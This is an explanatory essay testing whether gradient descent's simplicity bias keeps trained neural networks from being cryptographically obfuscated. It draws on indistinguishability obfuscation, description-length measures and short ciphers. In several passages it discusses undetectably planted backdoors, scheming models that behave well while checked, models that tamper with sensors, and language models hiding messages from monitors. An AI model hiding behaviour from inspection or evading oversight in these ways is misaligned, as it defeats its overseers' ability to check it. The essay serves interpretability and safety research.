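# Does the simplicity bias of gradient descent keep trained neural networks from being cryptographically obfuscated?

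## The argument and the ideas it rests on

A neural network is a computer program that consists mostly of numbers, called weights. An input, such as an image or a passage of text in numerical form, passes through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the results and applies a fixed rule to the sum. The largest language models have many billions of weights. An automatic procedure called gradient descent adjusts them until the network performs well, so no engineer chooses them by hand. Researchers often try to predict from the weights what a network will do in new circumstances.

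Cryptography gives a reason to doubt that they can always succeed. Cryptographers have found ways to rewrite a program so that it behaves exactly as before while its code reveals as little as possible about how it works. This is called obfuscation, and nothing in the theory exempts neural networks from it. One argument for thinking the danger is remote is that gradient descent favors simple functions, whereas obfuscation takes a long and deliberate construction. If so, an obfuscated network would almost never arise unless somebody set out to make one.

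### Training, functions and implementations

Gradient descent starts from random weights. The network processes some training examples, and a formula called the loss measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. For each weight, calculus gives the rate at which the loss would change if only that weight changed slightly. Gradient descent then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with new examples, often millions of times.

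A model with a single weight can show how gradient descent works. Suppose the output is *w* times the input, the correct output for the input 2 is 6, and *w* starts at 1. The model outputs 2, the squared error is 16, and the slope of that error with respect to *w* is −16. With a step size of 0.05, *w* rises by 0.8 to 1.8. In the next round, the slope is −9.6 and *w* rises to 2.28. After more rounds, it settles near 3. When developers train a language model to carry out tasks, a reward for success can replace the correct answers, but the weights still move in small steps toward a better score.

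The score depends only on a network's outputs, not on how the network computes them. A network's function is its mapping from inputs to outputs, and its implementation is the particular set of weights that computes that mapping. One function has a great many implementations. For example, swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves every output unchanged.

Implementations of the same function can also differ in how much they reveal. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives an example, found by Thomas Read, that works even with four on-off switches *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The rule "*a* and *b* and *c*, or else *c* and *d*" agrees with the simpler rule "*c* and *d*" except when *a*, *b* and *c* are on and *d* is off. A reader can easily spot this exception because the part "*a* and *b* and *c*" exists to produce it.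 The nested formula "(((*a* or *bd*) and *b*) or *cd*) and *c*", where *bd* means "*b* and *d*", simplifies to the first rule when multiplied out, so it computes the same function, but no part of it is set aside for the exception. In a version with many switches, the part of the first formula that produces the exception switches on for a vanishing share of random settings, while every gate in the nested formula receives every pattern of inputs at least one time in eight. A search for parts that almost never switch on would therefore find the exception in the first formula but miss it in the nested one.

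### Obfuscation, one-way functions and description length

Programmers were scrambling code for sport long before anyone had a theory of it. The winner of the 1998 International Obfuscated C Code Contest is a small block of punctuation and stray letters that translates between text and Morse code. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, reproduce it as a specimen of the practical craft. Their paper, which first appeared in 2001, set out to replace the craft with definitions. An obfuscator, in their terms, is an efficient procedure that turns any program P into a program O(P) with the same function and with code that is "unintelligible" in some sense. ("Efficient" means that the running time grows only moderately, as a polynomial, with the size of the problem.)

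The sense they examined most closely is the virtual black box, which requires that anything someone can efficiently compute from the code O(P) can also be efficiently computed by running P on chosen inputs, without seeing any code. For example, a program might answer "yes" to one secret password and "no" to everything else. If its code met this requirement, an attacker who studied it for hours would learn no more than they could by typing in guesses.

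Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. The proof idea uses two secret strings, α and β, and two programs. The first program returns β on the input α and zeros on any other input. The second takes a program as input, runs it on α, and returns 1 if the result is β. Anyone who has the code of both, however scrambled, can run the second on the first and get a 1. Anyone who can only run them can't distinguish the first program from one that always returns zeros, except by a lucky guess at α. The code therefore reveals at least one bit that can't feasibly be learned by running the programs. Proving the result for single circuits of fixed size takes more work and a cryptographic assumption. Barak and colleagues call the resulting counterexample "somewhat contrived". It may still be possible to obfuscate many particular programs in the full sense, and all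 programs in a weaker sense.

The weaker notion that matters most is indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. If two programs have the same size and behavior and one of them is obfuscated, no efficient test can tell which one it was. Suppose one program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to *n* one at a time and another computes *n*(*n* + 1)/2, with idle instructions added to make the sizes match. After iO, nobody could tell from the code which method the original used. The guarantee is narrower than that of a virtual black box, because the obfuscated program reveals anything that every program for the same function reveals. It is still strong enough to worry people who study neural networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a non-profit group in Berkeley that looks for mathematical ways to explain these networks. A personal overview of its work, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*,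 notes that most cryptographers believe iO exists and that it would apply to the algorithm inside a neural network as to any other.

Barak and colleagues assume in their theorem that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical outputs. Multiplication is the usual candidate. A computer can multiply two primes of a thousand digits each in a fraction of a second, but no published method for ordinary computers recovers the primes from the product in any practical time. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, though most of modern cryptography depends on them.

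Words like "simple" and "long construction" refer to description length, also known as Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object, however long the program takes to run. A string of a million zeros has a very short description, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has none much shorter than itself. The same overview from ARC gives the less obvious example of AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by reinforcement learning, with no training set. Its weights look like a huge table of arbitrary numbers, but a short program can compute them all from the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed. To do so, the program has to repeat the entire training. Resource-bounded complexity adds a time limit. Under a tight limit, the shortest program for AlphaZero's weights would have to be much longer, because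 it would not have time to recompute them from scratch.

### The argument in four steps

The argument seems to have no canonical statement. People make parts of it in passing, usually on the way to some other point. Put together, the parts give two premises and two inferences:

1. Ordinary training (gradient descent from a random start, on data and rewards that nobody has chosen in order to hide something) favors functions of low complexity among those that fit the data.
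2. Obfuscated programs have a high description length.
3. So ordinary training will rarely produce an obfuscated network. Obfuscation needs a designer.
4. So theorems about what a designer could hide say little about the networks that ordinary training produces.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a designer like the one in the last two steps, who controls a model's code, can provably plant behavior that no efficient inspection will find. This worst-case result establishes that such models exist but leaves open whether training ever produces one.

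Christiano and colleagues come closest to making the argument in print. They prove a result of this kind using iO, then remark that their construction is unlikely to arise from ordinary model training. *Information Theory and Cryptography*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, raises a similar doubt about language models hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. Cryptographically strong methods for doing this usually need far deeper circuits than a language model has. The agenda leaves open whether a network could learn such circuits and whether gradient descent would favor learning them. It also points out that a well-known method of planting undetectable behavior requires a network with special algebraic structure, including units that compute cosines.

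The fourth step has a close parallel in learning theory. *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2016) observes that most theoretical results imply that training a network is infeasible in the worst case, yet practitioners routinely train networks successfully. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the cryptographic versions of those results do not show that practical networks are unlearnable, and that practice may succeed because real data have structure, such as smoothness or a small number of relevant features, that the cryptographic constructions lack. The same argument about obfuscation would lack comparable evidence, because practitioners can see from a falling loss that training has escaped the worst case but have no such signal that the finished weights have escaped it too.

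The first premise has the most research behind it, although *A brief note on simplicity bias* suggests that many people know the idea mainly from informal summaries. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) proves that wide networks tend to compute simple functions before any training. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) proves that gradient descent on a certain artificial dataset yields a network that relies only on the simplest usable feature. *Simplicity bias in overparameterized machine learning* argues that the bias comes mainly from how networks are built, not from the optimizer. If so, "gradient descent favors simple functions" is imprecise, but this doesn't undermine the argument, which needs the whole procedure to yield simple functions, whichever part is responsible.

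The second premise has been examined much less, and the AlphaZero case suggests a possible problem with it. If a short program, a learning algorithm and a seed can specify a huge table of weights, then a short program, an obfuscator and a seed might specify a huge obfuscated table.

### Three things "obfuscated" can mean

People sometimes mean different things by "obfuscated network", and evidence that settles the question for one meaning can be irrelevant to another.

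(a) The weights are like the output of an obfuscator. A more readable program with the same behavior exists or once existed, and the weights hide it from every efficient method, including those nobody has invented yet.

(b) The network contains a computation that is infeasible to invert or predict. For example, it might compute a one-way function, so that someone who understood every step still couldn't work out which input leads to a given result.

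(c) Present methods cannot read the network. This depends as much on the state of research as on the weights, so it can stop being true if methods improve.

A puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street shows that a network can be obfuscated in one of these senses but not in the others. *Can you reverse engineer our neural network?* describes a network that the firm designed by hand and published with all its weights. The network outputs 0 for almost every input, and solvers had to find out what it was for. Those who looked at the weights saw whole numbers in orderly patterns, which training would be unlikely to produce, and eventually recognized MD5, a standard procedure for turning a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The network computes the MD5 fingerprint of its input and compares it with a stored one. It was therefore not obfuscated in sense (a), and it stopped being obfuscated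 in sense (c) once solvers had worked out how it functioned. It is still obfuscated in sense (b), because MD5 is very hard to run backwards, and even a solver who knows the whole algorithm can do little but guess at the right input.

The argument from simplicity is most persuasive against sense (a), where the known constructions are elaborate and fragile. Christiano and colleagues make a similar distinction. They call their own construction an unlikely product of training but consider looser, informal obfuscation "much more plausible" in trained models, citing the continuing effort to reverse engineer such networks. The argument is weaker against sense (b), because the code for a function like MD5 fits on a page or two and a preference for short programs would not rule it out. Sense (c) hardly needs a theoretical argument, because one can check how much of a given network researchers have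 managed to read.

### A simple function in unreadable weights

The main objection is that premise 1 is about functions, while premise 2 is about code. Training could strongly prefer simple functions without preferring legible implementations of them, since the loss depends only on the outputs. The two formulas for the four switches compute the same function, so they are equally simple in the sense of premise 1, but only one of them shows its exception openly. The objection also applies to goals. "Cooperate while anyone is checking" is a short instruction, even if the weights that carry it out are complicated. A commenter on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critical essay by a former ARC researcher, is willing to treat deep learning as roughly a preference for simplicity combined with evidence, but says this preference "doesn't necessarily get rid of scheming", in which a model feigns good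 behavior for its own ends.

The third step, that obfuscation needs a designer, is also open to doubt. Barak and colleagues joke that "total unintelligibility is the natural state of computer programs" and that programmers have to work hard to prevent it. If so, programs are legible only when someone designs them to be.

In *Theory and AI Alignment*, a talk from October 2025, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson gives a more technical version of the same suspicion. He discusses Paul Christiano's question about networks that take in 2*n* bits and put out *n* numbers. If the weights are random and each output is as likely to be negative as positive, the chance that all *n* outputs are negative on a given input is 1 in 2^*n*. There are 2^(2*n*) inputs, so one expects around 2^*n* of them to give all negatives. A network with no such input would be an extraordinary coincidence. Christiano conjectures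 that whenever this coincidence occurs, there is evidence that would let an efficient checker tell the network apart from a random one. Aaronson is skeptical and thinks that, by default, a network might have no such input for some "totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". This is a hunch about an open problem, and it concerns untrained networks, but it shows that a leading theorist finds it believable that a network could be obfuscated without anyone having arranged it.

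A defender of the argument can reply, at least for sense (a), that gradient descent has to reach an implementation by small steps, each of which lowers the loss. A cryptographic construction typically works only when all of its parts are in place, so half of one would not lower the loss, and training would have no gradient to follow toward the rest. This seems right, and it makes an accidental replica of a cryptographer's obfuscator very implausible. But it doesn't show that the weights training does reach are readable, because small steps can lead to a tangled implementation as well as to an orderly one.

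### What hangs on the answer

The question matters in practice because it bears on whether anyone could check what a trained system would do in rare situations. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* describes the general worry that a model may score well in training and still act unsafely when conditions change. Testing alone is a poor way to find rare failures. If a model does something disastrous on one input in a billion, a test on a million random inputs has about a 99.9 percent chance of missing it. UK AISI's alignment team adds that the failures may not be random. Theoretical guarantees usually allow a small fraction of errors, and the worst case for safety is a capable model that can choose where those errors occur.

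Reading a model's weights is attractive because it does not require an example of the failure. ARC hopes to use this approach to deduce from the learned algorithm how often a model would behave catastrophically. ARC concedes in its research overview that if an adversary could obfuscate the weights, standard analysis of the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. It proposes to get around this by watching the network while it trains.

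An earlier post, ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, illustrates what could go wrong with an example from number theory. If *n* is prime, then for any whole number *a*, the number *a*^*n* leaves the same remainder as *a* on division by *n*. The Fermat test checks this for a few random values of *a* and classifies *n* as prime if it holds for all of them. Some rare composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, also pass for every *a*. The smallest is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17, which passes because 560 is divisible by 2, 10 and 16, each one less than a prime factor of 561. Someone who knew only the Fermat test and searched for large "primes" with some further unusual property might collect Carmichael numbers and never learn of the mistake. ARC worries that an AI system's prediction of a good outcome could likewise be the same whether people really are safe or someone has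 tampered with the cameras.

For prime numbers, better tests exist that tell the two cases apart. The post gives perhaps a 20 percent chance that something similar holds in general, in a form strong enough to rule out tampering with sensors. If no efficient test exists in some case that matters, interpretability research cannot supply one, however much of the network it explains. The post also concedes that such a contrived example may interest only theorists. ARC looks for these examples because it wants methods that work in the worst case. A developer checking one particular network could accept a weaker method, provided that the simplicity argument is sound and ordinary training avoids the worst case. If the argument is unsound, the developer may need more than the finished weights, starting with a record of how training produced them.

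## Does an obfuscated program need a long description?

The second premise of the argument is that obfuscated programs have a high description length. Obfuscated code tends to be enormous and to look like noise, but it can still have a short description. Description length is the length of the shortest instructions for producing an object, and one way to produce an obfuscated program is to run the obfuscator on the original program. If the original and the obfuscator are both short, these instructions are short too, however long the result is.

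### A short recipe for a huge program

Let P be the original program, O the obfuscator, and r the seed, a string of random bits that O uses to scramble P. The obfuscated program is O(P; r). All of the randomness is in r, so the same P and r always give the same obfuscated program.

Write K(x) for the description length of x. One way to print O(P; r) is to use a program with four parts: the shortest description of P, the shortest description of O, the bits of r, and a fixed instruction to rebuild P and O, run O on P with the seed r, and print the output. The shortest program that prints O(P; r) can't be longer than this one, so

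K(O(P; r)) ≤ K(P) + K(O) + |r| + small terms,

where |r| is the number of bits in r. The small terms pay for the fixed instruction and for marking where one part ends and the next begins. Without such marks, the string 0000 could mean 00 followed by 00, or 0 followed by 000. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives a standard remedy, which is to put a coded statement of its length in front of each string. For a string of n bits this adds about 2 log n + 1 bits (with logarithms to base 2), or 41 bits for a string of a million. The inequality is a case of a general rule, which Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, write as K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c for a constant c. A deterministic procedure can add little more to the description length of its input than the length of its own description.

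Suppose, to use made-up but plausible numbers, that P takes 10,000 bits, the obfuscator a million bits and the seed 256 bits, and that the obfuscated program fills 10^12 bits, or 125 gigabytes. If we generously allow 1,000 bits for the small terms, the recipe comes to about 1.01 million bits, or 126 kilobytes. The obfuscated program is almost a million times longer than that. Fewer than one in 2^100 strings of a given length has a description more than 100 bits shorter than itself, so the obfuscated program has a far lower K than almost all strings of its length.

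A real obfuscator may use far more than 256 random bits. If they all came from coin flips, the output could have a much longer description. A designer can avoid this by stretching a short seed with a pseudorandom generator, a short program whose output no efficient test can distinguish from coin flips. The obfuscation stays just as secure against efficient attackers, because an attacker who did noticeably better against the stretched seed would have found such a test. Even with real coin flips, the extra length would come only from listing the random bits, so it wouldn't measure how elaborate the obfuscation was.

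The recipe for O(P; r) is short, but it is still about a million bits longer than the recipe for P. A defender of the argument could point out that in some idealized theories of inference, each extra bit of description halves the initial probability of a hypothesis, so a million extra bits would make the obfuscated version extremely unlikely. But this requires a different premise, that training weighs implementations by their description length. The research on simplicity bias is about functions, and P and O(P; r) compute the same function.

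The original premise would also be impossible to confirm for any particular large network. Finzi and colleagues cite a theorem by Gregory Chaitin that every formal system of mathematics has a number L such that the system cannot prove, of any specific string, that its description length is greater than L. This holds even though nearly all long strings have description lengths greater than L. L is often no more than a few thousand bits, which is tiny compared with the size of a modern model's weights.

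### Trained networks have short recipes too

The inequality also holds if gradient descent replaces the obfuscator. A trained network is the output of a training procedure applied to some data with some seed, which is why AlphaZero's weights have such a short description. A language model needs a longer description, because that description has to include training data. Still, recent work has found surprisingly short descriptions of language models by encoding how they learned rather than their weights.

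An older method of this kind is prequential coding. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender uses the network's predictions to compress the first batch of data and sends it, and both sides then train on that batch. They repeat this with further batches until the receiver has the trained network, without the sender ever transmitting the weights. The drawback is that the sender has to encode every detail of the data, including unpredictable details that the network never learns.

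*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) removes most of this overhead. A student network generates candidate training examples by sampling from its own predictions, using a random seed shared with the receiver. A teacher network, usually one that is learning from real data, picks the candidate that the student will train on, and the message records only which one it picked. When the two networks' predictions agree, the first candidate will do, so the record takes almost no bits. Otherwise, its length in bits is roughly the relative entropy between teacher and student, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of predictions are. The receiver can rebuild the student from these records without the teacher.

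For language models that balance size and training data efficiently, the code was about one bit per weight, while the best methods that compress the weights directly need up to four bits. Among models that performed equally well, those with more weights had shorter codes.

These codes do little to help anyone understand a network. Qiu and colleagues point out that a model with billions of weights, trained on only a few examples, must have a very short description, yet its weights are typically neither mostly zeros nor built from a few repeated patterns. The short description is a set of instructions for repeating the training, and following them would produce the same unexplained weights. An attacker facing an obfuscated program is even worse off, because the short description exists but the attacker doesn't have it.

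So both readable and unreadable programs can have short descriptions, and plain description length cannot show that a simplicity bias favors readable ones. The argument needs some other measure on which obfuscated programs score higher.

### Complexity under a time limit

An obvious fix is to use resource-bounded complexity, K^t(x), which is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. For AlphaZero's weights, K^t(x) is far greater than K(x) when t is small.

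A time limit makes much less difference to an obfuscated program. A practical obfuscator must be efficient, so the recipe "run O on P with seed r" is efficient too, and the same inequality holds for K^t once t exceeds the recipe's running time. In the example above, printing the output alone takes about 10^12 steps. A time limit can rule out the recipe only if it is long enough to print the program but too short to obfuscate it. Finzi and colleagues note that time-bounded description length has the same weakness for pseudorandom generators. If a generator stretches k bits into n, its output can look random but still has a time-bounded description of at most k bits plus a constant.

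Both K and K^t measure the length of a recipe without asking whether anyone could find it. A person trying to read a network has the finished product and must work backwards. Finzi and colleagues propose a pair of measures for someone in that position. They imagine an observer who looks for the best model M of some data X, among all models that run within a time limit T. The best model is the one that minimizes

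|M| + E[log 1/M(X)],

the length of the model plus the average number of bits needed to pin down the data once the model is known. The length of the best model is the "epiplexity" of the data, meaning the structure that this observer can extract. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which is whatever still looks like noise.

The definition requires a model to be able, within the time limit, both to produce samples and to compute the probability of any given string. A pseudorandom generator can do the first but not the second, because it would have to find which seeds, if any, produce that string. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer limited to polynomial time, the generator's n-bit output has a time-bounded entropy between n − 2 − nε and n + c bits, where ε is the tiny advantage of the best efficient test and c is a constant. Its epiplexity is at most c + nε. The output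 is therefore almost all noise to this observer, even though a seed of k bits determines the whole string.

An older measure called sophistication also separates structure from noise, but for observers with unlimited time. The sophistication of a string x is the length of the shortest description of a set in which x is a typical member, meaning that picking x out of the set takes about as many bits as picking out any other member. A record of a million coin flips has a high description length but almost no sophistication, because it is typical of the set of all million-bit strings, which has a short description. An obfuscated version of P is typical of the set of all obfuscations of P under different seeds. Describing this set takes about K(P) + K(O) bits, so in the example the sophistication of a typical output is at most about a million bits.

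An observer with limited time probably could not use that set, because iO is meant to stop anyone from recognizing P's obfuscations among those of other equivalent programs. Much of the code would look like noise to this observer, but not all of it could, since it has to run as a program.

This makes the second premise hard to defend with either of the bounded measures. If training avoided weights with a lot of visible structure, that might not rule out obfuscated weights, because an efficient observer sees little structure in them. If training avoided weights that look like noise, it would have to avoid the random weights it starts from.

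An experiment by Finzi and colleagues suggests that the premise should be restated, because programs of the same length can differ greatly in how hard they are to learn. They trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Each cell is on or off, and a fixed rule sets its next state from its current state and those of its two neighbors. There are 256 such rules, so each takes 8 bits to write down. The models quickly learned to predict rule 15 almost perfectly. On rule 54 they improved slowly throughout training, and on rule 30 they made no progress.

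Being easy for gradient descent to learn is therefore quite different from having a short description. This could help a defender of the argument, because gradient descent might also be unable to find obfuscated programs. Finzi and colleagues mention in a footnote that one could restrict the observer to models that a given training procedure can reach. Such a measure would fit the argument much better than K does, but it would make the second premise a claim about what training can find, which needs experimental support.

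ARC is exploring the related idea that a good explanation of AlphaZero might be a sequence of programs that produce it, each longer than the last but faster to run. The overview describes this part of the agenda as half-baked and says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example.

### The first circuit on the list

A construction by Barak and colleagues is an even bigger problem for the second premise. A circuit is a program built from a fixed number of logic gates. The construction obfuscates a circuit C by going through all circuits of the same size in a fixed order, like words in a dictionary, and outputting the first one that computes the same function as C.

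This is a perfect indistinguishability obfuscator. If two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, the search applies the same test to the same list and stops at the same circuit, so even someone with unlimited computing power could not tell which circuit it began with. However, the procedure is too slow to be practical. The number of circuits grows exponentially with their size, and checking whether two circuits always agree can mean trying every input. With 100 input bits, that is about 10^30 inputs for each comparison.

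The output is also about as simple, in the sense of K, as any implementation of its function can be. A program can print it given any description of the function, the size of the circuit, and a brief instruction to search the list for the first circuit that computes the function. The original circuit often has a longer description, because it can include arbitrary choices by whoever wrote it.

Jain, Lin and Sahai (2022), in *Indistinguishability obfuscation*, illustrate the principle with a polynomial. The expression (x + y)^16 − (x − y)^16 equals a sum of eight terms, starting with 32x^15y and 1120x^13y^3. If everyone multiplies out their polynomials and writes the terms in a standard order, nobody can tell who began with the compact version. Mathematicians call this standard version a canonical form. Multiplying out can make a polynomial with many variables exponentially longer, so it is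 rarely a practical way to hide anything. Jain, Lin and Sahai describe iO as a "pseudocanonical" form because no efficient test can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two equivalent programs, even though those versions are not identical.

Suppose the first-circuit procedure output the smallest circuit of any size that computes the function, using dictionary order to break ties. It would still give the same output for all equivalent circuits, so it would still be a perfect iO. A training procedure that always produced the smallest circuit for whatever function it learned would therefore also meet the definition of iO. This means that even the strongest possible bias toward simple implementations would not prevent this kind of obfuscation.

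This is consistent with the definition of iO, which requires hiding only how the original was written. Goldwasser and Rothblum (2007), in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation*, complain that the first-circuit construction reveals a small circuit equivalent to the original, which for some functions is "a great deal of information to give away."

They also give an example in which a perfect iO hides nothing that a reader would want to know. An ordered decision diagram is a flowchart that checks the input bits one at a time, in a fixed order, and ends at 0 or 1. Each function has exactly one smallest diagram, which can be found efficiently from any other reasonably small diagram for that function. Replacing a diagram with the smallest equivalent one is therefore an efficient and perfect iO for diagrams. But if a function outputs 1 only for a single secret password, its smallest diagram is a chain of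 checks, one for each bit of the password, and anyone can read the password by following the chain to the 1.

The smallest implementation isn't guaranteed to be easy to read either. Minimizing a circuit can merge steps that a person would keep apart and reuse one intermediate result for several unrelated purposes. A longer version with separate parts might be much clearer. Even a small program can be hard to read when nobody has tried to hide anything, which fits Barak and colleagues' joke that unintelligibility is the "natural state" of programs.

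But the joke is weak evidence that a determined expert couldn't understand unplanned code. Jain, Lin and Sahai report that a 2021 contest for practical methods of obfuscation received 97 submissions, and attackers broke every one before the contest ended. If programmers fail this often when they try to make code unreadable, experts may well be able to decipher accidentally unreadable code with similar effort.

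### Best-possible obfuscation

Goldwasser and Rothblum wanted a more direct definition of what an obfuscated program conceals. They call an obfuscator "best-possible" if its output reveals no more than any other program with the same function and a similar size. More precisely, if two circuits C1 and C2 have the same size and function, some efficient procedure must be able to work out from C2 itself anything that an efficient attacker can work out from the obfuscated version of C1.

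For efficient obfuscators, this is equivalent to iO. To see why iO is enough, suppose an attacker can extract some fact from O(C1). Someone who has only C2 can obfuscate it and run the same attack on O(C2). The attack must give essentially the same results, because no efficient test can tell O(C1) from O(C2). The proof needs the obfuscator to be efficient because this person has to run it.

The first-circuit obfuscator is not efficient, and it almost certainly fails the stronger definition. If a logical formula is false for every setting of its variables, the smallest equivalent circuit simply outputs "false". That circuit reveals that the formula is never true, which someone with only the original formula may have no feasible way to discover. Goldwasser and Rothblum prove that if any obfuscator, however slow, met the best-possible standard perfectly for even a very simple class of formulas,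 the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of increasingly hard classes of problems, would collapse to its second level. Most complexity theorists believe that it never collapses.

The example is encouraging for anyone who wants to check a network. A smallest circuit has no parts that never affect the output, so it would settle some questions that are infeasible to answer from a larger implementation. If a network could never produce some dangerous output, the smallest circuit for checking whether a given input produces it would always return "no". If a rare trigger could produce it, some of the circuit's gates would have to detect the trigger, although they might also help compute other things.

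The equivalence also shows that iO alone does not make a program hard to understand. If P were equal to NP, a vast range of search problems could be solved efficiently, including finding the first circuit. Goldwasser and Rothblum point out that perfect and efficient iO would then exist for all circuits, but one-way functions would not exist and very little could stay secret. Best-possible obfuscation makes a program as hard to read as the hardest-to-read program of similar size with the same function, so if all of those programs are easy to read, the obfuscated one is too.

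How much an obfuscator can hide therefore depends on how large the obfuscated program is allowed to be. Barak and colleagues prove a version of this that they call "competitiveness". Suppose another obfuscator makes programs much larger. If we first pad two programs with idle instructions to the size of its outputs, an efficient iO hides the differences between them essentially as well as the other obfuscator does, even if they compute different functions. A larger size allows more implementations of each function, including some that may be harder to read.

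### The price in size

Obfuscated programs are usually larger than plain ones, and in practice they have been vastly larger, which gives the simplicity argument some support. An implementation from 2014 took about seven hours on a 32-core machine to obfuscate a program that recognizes one 16-bit password, and the result filled 31 gigabytes. A table listing the correct answer for all 65,536 possible inputs would fit in 8 kilobytes. Later constructions rest on much firmer assumptions, but Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) still write in *Diamond iO* that iO "remains far from practical". They attribute much of the inefficiency to the obfuscated circuit having to rerun an encryption algorithm for each bit of the input.

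In theory, obfuscation can add far less length. Earlier constructions had already produced obfuscated programs about twice the size of the original, plus an overhead that depends on the security level and input length but not on the program's size. In *On Succinct Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs* (2025), Jain, Jin and colleagues go below a factor of two for a large class of useful programs. Their method works best when a series of tiny edits can turn one of the programs to be made indistinguishable into the other without ever changing the function or taking up much extra space.

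In these results, a program's size is the length of its code, and short code can run for a long time by repeating the same instructions. A circuit needs a separate gate for every step, and a neural network is more like a circuit because each pass through it uses a fixed number of operations. For circuits, Jain, Jin and colleagues cite a simultaneous result by other researchers that rules out iO whose output is only very slightly larger than the original. Some applications of iO also need padding before obfuscation, and an earlier result shows that this is sometimes unavoidable.

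Size could therefore replace description length in the second premise, which would become the claim that obfuscated programs are usually larger than plain programs with the same function. This claim is much easier to defend, although in theory the difference in size may be no more than a factor of two, and the smallest-circuit construction is an exception. But the first premise is only about functions, so it no longer fits the second. The argument now works only if training prefers small implementations among all those that give the same outputs.

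Nothing in gradient descent obviously produces this preference for small implementations. Developers set the number of weights before training, and ordinary training doesn't change it, so an implementation can be "small" only by leaving much of the network unused or free to vary. One simple reason to expect the preference is that a computation that constrains fewer weights is contained in more settings of the whole network, so a random choice among settings with the same function would land on it more often.

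## Short programs that resist analysis

Even if training prefers small implementations, it could still produce a network that is obfuscated in sense (b). A program shorter than a thousand bits can compute something that people can't predict or reverse, even when they understand every line.

### A cipher with a two-line core

A cipher scrambles a block of data using a secret key. In 1994, David Wheeler and Roger Needham published the Tiny Encryption Algorithm (TEA), a cipher meant to be short enough for almost any machine. With one-letter variable names, the routine takes about 110 characters of C code, or just under 900 bits. The key adds 128 bits, for a total of about 1,000.

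Speck, which the US National Security Agency published in 2013, has an even simpler core. Its smallest version scrambles two 16-bit numbers, *x* and *y*, by repeating one round 22 times with a different round key *k* each time:

1. Rotate the bits of *x* seven places to the right, so that bits falling off one end return at the other.
2. Add *y* to *x*, dropping anything beyond 16 bits.
3. Flip each bit of *x* where *k* has a 1.
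4. Rotate *y* two places to the left, then flip each of its bits where the new *x* has a 1.

In C, this is

```
x = (x>>7 | x<<9) + y ^ k;
y = (y<<2 | y>>14) ^ x;
```

Suppose *x* is 128, *y* is 1 and *k* is 5. In binary, 128 is a 1 followed by seven zeros, so the rotation turns it into 1. Adding *y* gives 2, or 010. The key 5 is 101 in binary, so it flips the first and last bits to give 111, and *x* becomes 7. Next, *y* rotates from 1 to 4, or 100. The new *x* is 111, so it flips all three bits to give 011, and *y* becomes 3. A second round with the same key would turn (7, 3) into (3590, 3594). After several more rounds, changing any one bit of the input flips about half of the output bits.

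Anyone who has the key can undo these steps one at a time. A cipher made only of rotations and flips would be easy to break even without the key, because it would reduce to a set of linear equations. Addition makes the equations nonlinear because it carries digits from one column into the next. Over many rounds, they become too complicated to solve by any known method. In the decade after Speck appeared, cryptanalysts broke only versions with fewer rounds.

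If a network stored the key in its weights, a reader could find it. To be obfuscated in sense (b), the network would have to use its input as the key. For example, a program could encrypt a block of zeros using a larger version of Speck, which has 128-bit keys and blocks, with the program's input as the key. It would do something unusual only if the result equaled a stored number *t*. As with the Jane Street puzzle, a reader could only guess at the right input, and trying all 2^128 possibilities would take about 10^19 years at a trillion guesses per second. If *t* were chosen at random rather than by a designer, there would be about a 63 percent chance that some input produces it, and the reader would have no practical way to find out whether one does.

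Nobody has proved that these ciphers are hard to break, and some are weaker than they look. Someone may still find a way to analyze a short program that seems impossible to analyze. Every TEA key has three others that encrypt in the same way, and hackers used this to get past a security check in Microsoft's first Xbox. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods used online, in the course of tests on models not yet released. These flaws are mathematical and as old as the methods themselves, but they do not affect the new US standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

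### A one-way function with almost no depth

A function doesn't have to be deep to be hard to invert, although ciphers like Speck need many rounds, and a neural network would need several layers for each round. UK AISI raised the same difficulty about hidden messages.

In 2000, Oded Goldreich proposed a candidate one-way function in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits. A fixed, random-looking pattern selects, say, five input bits for each output bit, and the same small rule combines them each time. One much-studied rule computes *a* + *b* + *c* + *de* from the five bits and outputs 1 if the total is odd. For the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, the total is 3, so the output is 1.

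Inverting the function means finding inputs that satisfy all of these equations at once. A computer could do this quickly if the equations were linear, but the product *de* makes them nonlinear. Nobody has published an efficient method for inverting the function when it has as many outputs as inputs and the wiring is well spread out.

With 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, listing the wiring takes 5 × 1,024 × 10 = 51,200 bits, because each output depends on five inputs and naming an input takes 10 bits. The rule needs only a 32-bit table. A program could instead generate the wiring from a short seed, which would reduce the total to one or two thousand bits.

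The function fits in a shallow network. Of the 32 possible patterns of five bits, 16 give an output of 1, so each output needs only 16 hidden units, each switching on for a different one of those patterns. This takes a single hidden layer of 16,384 units and roughly 100,000 weights.

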